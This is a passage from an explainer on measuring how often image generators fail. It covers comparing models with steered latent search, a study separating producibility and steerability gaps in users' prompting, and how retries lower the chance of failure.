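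If failures are too rare for this, the tester can run a steered search against each model with the same starting pictures, budget and stopping rule, and count only confirmed failures. This shows which model is easier to break with that search, which may not be the one that fails more often. Testing all the models on pictures steered against only one of them would make that model look worse. Totals can also mislead, as FailureAtlas warns about its own slice counts.

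### What users can reach

When the tested model is the generator, its failure rate also depends on what people type. Vafa and colleagues separate what a generator can produce from what its users can get it to produce. They divide a user's disappointment into two gaps:

$$\underbrace{\text{best possible}-\text{best producible}}_{\text{producibility gap}}+\underbrace{\text{best producible}-\text{what the user got}}_{\text{steerability gap}} .$$

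In their experiment, people tried to reproduce a target picture by prompting the same generator that had made it, so the experiment measures only the second gap. Across ten text-to-image models and 554 target pictures, other people rated 60% of the attempts as unsatisfactory. In more than half of the cases, the user's first prompt described the target better than it described the picture generated from that prompt. Letting users choose the random seed made no significant difference.

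The 60% may include good pictures that match the target poorly, so it doesn't measure how often generators make bad pictures. But it shows why a search through latent codes can't measure how often generators disappoint users. The search can reach failures that no user will see, and it doesn't count a well-drawn picture that isn't what the user wanted. To estimate how often generators disappoint users, a tester needs prompts from real users, in the proportions in which they type them.

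Users can also try again. Vafa and colleagues' program made 20 blind rewrites of the first prompt and achieved 87% of the improvement that people made in five attempts, so much of the benefit of retrying comes from having more pictures to choose from. If a prompt fails 30% of the time, four tries with fresh noise will all fail in fewer than 1% of cases. For "A photo of a cat tracking bears", which fails 96% of the time, all four would fail in 85% of cases.
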